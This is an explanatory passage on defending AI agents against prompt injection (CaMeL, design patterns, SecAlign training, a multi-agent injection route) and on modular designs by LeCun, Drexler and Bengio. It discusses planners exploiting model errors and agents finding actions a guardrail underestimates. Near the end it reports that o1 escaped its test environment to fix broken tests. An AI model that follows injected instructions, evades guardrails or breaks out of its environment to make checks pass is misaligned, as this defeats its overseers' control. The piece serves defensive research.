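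The branches give an attacker more ways to influence the program. A misleading image on a web page can make the perception model report something false and send the program down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies help little here because "click at this point", unlike "send money", has no clear meaning and may do anything. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or consulting a second model, makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

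FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), works more like an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues describe its planner as choosing one action at a time, but the system hides untrusted results from the planner. The planner still can't act on instructions it hasn't seen, so the landlord's letter remains a problem.

### Narrower agents

Many agents don't need to do whatever a letter asks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building more limited ones. Besides Willison's pattern and CaMeL's, they describe four others:

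| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | The agent can't use what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Outside text can change the contents of an e-mail already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each file and returns something harmless, such as yes or no | A file can get itself wrongly counted as an invoice |
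| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then deletes the request before writing the answer | The request can still influence the query |

The first pattern would suit a customer service assistant that only has to send people to the right page. The last pattern protects a company from customers who try to exploit its chatbot, for instance by talking it into a discount.

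### Training one model to ignore instructions

The rival approach keeps a single model and trains it to follow the user and ignore instructions in outside text. One such method, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers, making the one that follows the user more likely than the one that follows the planted instruction. Li and colleagues describe Meta's version as the open model Llama 3.3 70B with further training.

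Such training makes a model more secure but has drawbacks. On *SecFid*, a benchmark for the hidden side effects of these defences, the untreated Llama 3.3 70B scores 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. With SecAlign, security rises to 99.3% but fidelity falls to 71.0%. The training also requires access to a model's weights, whereas CaMeL works with models whose internals are inaccessible, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

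The newest commercial models resist attacks well without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents and attacked each model 949 times. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. On this evidence, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks it completes without measurably improving security.

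But zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 independent messages succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.996^1000 ≈ 0.98.

Attackers also adapt in ways that a benchmark's fixed attacks do not. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model tested. The same statistical doubt applies to CaMeL's score of zero and to the score of the text-cleaning model, which its developers attribute to weak attacks in the benchmarks. The case for CaMeL therefore has to rest on its design, because the scores can't show whether a system is guaranteed to block attacks or has only blocked the ones tested.

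### Why ordinary code has to enforce the limit

Of the four kinds of separation, CaMeL needs restricted information flow, which its interpreter enforces without any learned parts. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same language model as planner and reader in every agent, so CaMeL doesn't need separate weights or separate training. A trained model may treat outside text as data in every test and still fail on a wording its training didn't cover. CaMeL's planner can't fail this way because it never receives the text. The interpreter may have bugs, but programmers can look for them in its code, and a fix works for every text.

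The separation protects agents only where code enforces it. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for information about job applicants and the other to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's planner never received the summary, but its program inserted the text into the instructions for the sending agent, whose planner treated them as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database could therefore add a step to the sending agent's program. The researchers fixed this by adding a second channel for data and making the interpreter reject any instruction computed from a tool's output. Before the fix, attacks succeeded in about 0.5% of cases against two of the five models, always by this route. Afterwards none succeeded, and performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

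Code can also limit an agent whose planner reads everything. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a program before it runs. If the rules allow a bibliography to contain only entries from a trusted database, a program that adds anything else won't pass. The model can read a search result before writing its next program, which has to pass the same check. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also uses a single agent without a separate planner, and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. These designs can handle plans that depend on what the agent reads, but outside text may still lead the model to do anything the rules permit. CaMeL without policies has the opposite weakness,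 since it fixes the steps but doesn't check the values.

Companies seem to be adopting checks on agents' actions without separating reading from planning. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a trade-press article that cites research from April 2026, states that no mainstream agent software uses CaMeL or Willison's pattern. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to block tool calls unless a rule allows them and to require a person's approval for high-impact actions. These checks resemble the layer that checks each proposed path in Waymo's cars, except that they rely on written rules and Waymo's layer uses AI.

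## Proposals to build general AI from separate parts

Checks on tool calls limit a software agent from outside. Some researchers want to divide the AI itself, building a general system that can learn most of the tasks people do from separate parts, arranged so that the whole would be safe. Yann LeCun would give such a system drives that learning can't change. Eric Drexler would replace the single system with many limited services. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

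### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what would follow from a given action.
- The cost module gives each state a number for the agent's discomfort. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
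- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions a₀, a₁ and so on. Starting from the perceived state s₀, the world model predicts each state from the one before:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

The cost module adds up the discomfort of the predicted states,

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T),

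and the actor changes its proposal until it finds a series with a low F. It carries out the first action, and then the whole process starts again from what the sensors now show. Since every module is differentiable, the actor can calculate how a small change to any action would change F. Without a world model it would have to try out the variations in reality, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous.

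Robots built on these ideas often search by sampling instead, using the cross-entropy method. Suppose a gripper is 10 cm to the left of a cup, and the planner has to minimize the predicted distance between them. It samples five random moves of −6, 1, 4, 7 and 12 cm, where positive numbers are moves to the right. The predicted distances after these moves are 16, 9, 6, 3 and 2 cm. The planner averages the best two moves, 7 and 12 cm, to get 9.5 cm, and samples new moves around that value. After several rounds it returns the average.

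LeCun relies on the intrinsic cost to make the agent safe. It could make a robot avoid extreme heat or find human pain unpleasant, and he wants it to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator sets how much each part of the cost counts, so a rule against hurting people could stay unchanged and still be given almost no weight. The intrinsic cost also scores states supplied by modules that learn. If the world model wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will step aside, the plan's total cost, F, will not include the cost of hitting her. Finally, the agent can train a policy to imitate plans it has practised. The policy then acts directly on the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost.

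The modules have separate weights, but they exchange learned representations that people can't necessarily read. The configurator also primes perception to extract what the task requires, so perception isn't encapsulated. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to train the critic or build the configurator. LeCun (2023) presented the same modules as "objective-driven AI".

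### What the robots can do

Researchers have developed the world model further than the other parts. LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts embeddings instead of pixels, so it can leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To give the robot a task, they showed it a photograph of the desired result. The system looked for a plan that minimized the distance between the photograph's embedding and the embedding it predicted for the end of the plan.

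They tested it on arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. Octo, the system they compared it with, learned by imitation to go from images to actions without planning:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
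| Pick up a cup / a box and put it elsewhere | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that generated video needed four minutes and never completed the last task. But the researchers helped V-JEPA 2 by trying camera positions until one worked well. For the last task, they also supplied two photographs of intermediate stages, and the robot switched between goals on a fixed schedule. This extra help may be why the robot moved the box more reliably than it grasped it.

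Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photographs and scaled the predictor up to eight billion parameters, with training data from 12 kinds of robot. In simulation, small models left the arm stuck behind an obstacle, while larger ones moved it around. This improvement became predictable only after training included predictions ten steps ahead instead of two. On a real arm, the largest model and two of Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action models succeeded at these rates:

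| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues present the other models only as context, because those models received written instructions and had further training on data from this type of robot. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that data. The table therefore doesn't show whether planning with a world model works better than going directly from images to actions.

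A more structured interface seems to help with planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and reaches 86.1% on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Changing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its score to 58.3%, so the remaining gain probably comes from the object structure and how the system compares predictions with the goal.

Distant goals remain hard to reach. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), planners that choose individual movements in a maze succeed at most 1% of the time when the goal is two cells away. Planners that choose from learned sequences of movements do better, but their success falls from 71–90% at one cell to 3–11% at four. LeCun also wanted the world model to represent several possible futures, whereas RoboJEPA predicts only one. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a version of JEPA that represents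 uncertainty has worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA do not include LeCun's intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. Their planners score plans only by how closely the end result matches the photograph, so they would not penalize a plan in which the arm hits someone's hand on the way to the right place. The robots are evidence that a separate world model can support planning, but they don't test LeCun's claim that a fixed cost would make an agent safe.

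### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI would resemble a single mind pursuing its goals. He starts from the observation that people develop and use AI to perform tasks for someone. The AI and rationality forum LessWrong defines his term "service" as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a manual fits this definition, but making a company as rich as possible does not, because that task has no natural end.

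General ability would come from services for many tasks, including developing new services. If someone needs a program to inspect a new kind of bridge, other services could collect the data, train the program and test it. In a passage quoted by EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler allows for agents as "a class of service-providing products" but denies that progress requires them. The safety claim is that people could get the benefits of general AI without handing an open-ended goal to one system.

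Drexler's proposal is more a way of understanding AI development than a blueprint, so nobody can build and test it as a whole. Since 2019, one large model has often supplied many services, from translation to programming. This fits his definition of a service, which limits each task and doesn't require separate weights. But the model can do far more than each service requires, so often only the instructions and surrounding software limit what a service does.

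### A system that explains and predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a Scientist AI made of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

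Taking away a system's ability to act isn't enough, because its answers can also change the world. Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to fail this week, and the public will read the answer. An answer of 2% would keep customers calm, and the probability would in fact be 2%, while an answer of 90% would make them rush to withdraw their money and raise the probability to 90%. Either answer would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives.

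Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting the system to counterfactual queries. In the bank example, someone could ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody learned the answer, so there is no longer a choice between two self-fulfilling predictions. They also suggest a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so that training doesn't reward answers for their effects.

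The 2025 paper sets out a research plan rather than a working system. In June of that year, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea.

### Understanding and acting

Drexler's and Bengio's proposals restrict how a system's understanding of the world leads to action, but they do not separate perception from reasoning. A service that reads X-rays could be one end-to-end network, and so could a predictor that answers questions about photographs.

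Separating perception from reasoning helps investigators find an object that the system misread, and it can keep a planner from following instructions in a hostile e-mail. It doesn't help when the planner has a harmful goal, because an accurate description of the world makes such a planner more effective. Separating understanding from acting matters more in that case.

The separation is also easy to undo. Anyone with access to a good predictor can ask how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve a goal, then carry out the most promising one. This is LeCun's planning method with a Scientist AI as the world model. The whole system is now an agent, even though the predictor hasn't changed. Its safety therefore depends on who can query the predictor and what can act on the answers. Something outside the predictor has to enforce limits on both, as CaMeL's interpreter does for software agents.

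### Would a single agent win?

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs limited to computation will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. People have to approve and carry out whatever such a tool recommends, while an agent can act immediately. He also argued that every problem is fundamentally a problem of choosing actions. Even a system that only classifies images would benefit from choosing which images to learn from and how long to examine each one.

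One reply is that systems can learn a lot without acting. V-JEPA 2 learned from other people's videos and from recordings of a robot that people controlled, and it still planned for robots in unfamiliar labs. This weakens the claim about intelligence, but an agent choosing its own data might have learned more. Sutton's bitter lesson supports learning over hand-designed divisions, but it doesn't settle whether the learned system has to act.

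Companies do build agents, which directly supports the economic half of Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that argues AI is dangerous, attributes this to user demand. Drexler's model allows for agents as products, so their popularity doesn't refute it, but it is a problem for any safety plan that requires companies to build only systems that predict.

### Plans that exploit the model

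A planner chooses the plan that its model scores best, but a plan can score well either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 300 plans are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the best score will look, on average, about 2.9 points better than it is. This error grows as the planner considers more plans.

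Tian, Wen and Li (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, 2026) measured the effect in released world models. In one task, the planner had to move through a door between two rooms. They let it search for 30 rounds and executed its current plan after each one. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost had kept falling. After 60 rounds, it succeeded on 28%. The final plan at 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

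In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the planner failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems it had previously solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Exploitation is therefore common in these systems but not inevitable.

On the task with the two rooms, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. Limiting the size of the actions, as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2, reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on this task, but left it at 16% on a task with a robot arm and a cube.

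Tian and colleagues then added a separate check without changing the world model. A small network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states. If this estimate doesn't match the planned movement, the plan gets a penalty. With the check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer.

Replanning every few actions also helps, because the robot can correct its course. Even with replanning, the check raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%. Other researchers change the training or the search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains the model on paths that the planner produces. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks the gradients that would let a planner exploit errors in how the model responds to small changes in state.

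This is the best-supported of the objections, though the evidence comes from simple tasks. It applies to LeCun's design even if the intrinsic cost is perfect, because a dangerous plan will still score well if the world model predicts a harmless result. It also applies to a Scientist AI used as a guardrail, because an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve may find ones whose danger the guardrail underestimates. It is still disputed whether honest uncertainty estimates would prevent this in a very capable system.

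### Goals inside a predictor

*Tools want to become agents* argues against relying on tools. If someone asks an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since it is one of those resources. For example, if a company asks how to cut its electricity bill, the answer may be to give the AI control of the building. The company can refuse, or ask only for predictions, but refusing means accepting a higher bill.

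Another worry is that a predictor may contain processes that pursue goals. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network has to work out what would help that player win. A system that predicts people in general may need to work out what would help them achieve many other goals. It doesn't follow that any of these processes could influence the system's answers to serve their own goals.

*If Anyone Builds It* points to OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This is evidence that training a model to solve problems can make it take unexpected initiative. It is weaker evidence about a system trained only to predict, and Bengio and colleagues designed their training restrictions to avoid the pressure that training on problem-solving creates. They claim only to reduce the risk that agency emerges.

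### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

A limit on each part doesn't necessarily limit the whole. If a service may run for only an hour but its result can start another run, the chain can continue for years. Small risks also add up, as they do with repeated prompt injections. If a guardrail allows any action with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at that limit has a 9.5% daily chance of causing harm, assuming the risks are independent.

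The evidence that parts can combine badly comes from much smaller systems. In Tempe, the rule for unknown objects and the rule for discarding past positions did more damage together than either would have done alone. Connecting several protected software agents also exposed them to attacks that would not have worked on any of them alone. Nobody yet knows how often this would happen in a large economy of AI services.

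Drexler's design gives engineers places to intervene. They can inspect what one service sends to another, limit the total amount sent, and have one service review another's work. That review is less useful if both services run on the same language model, because they then tend to fail together.
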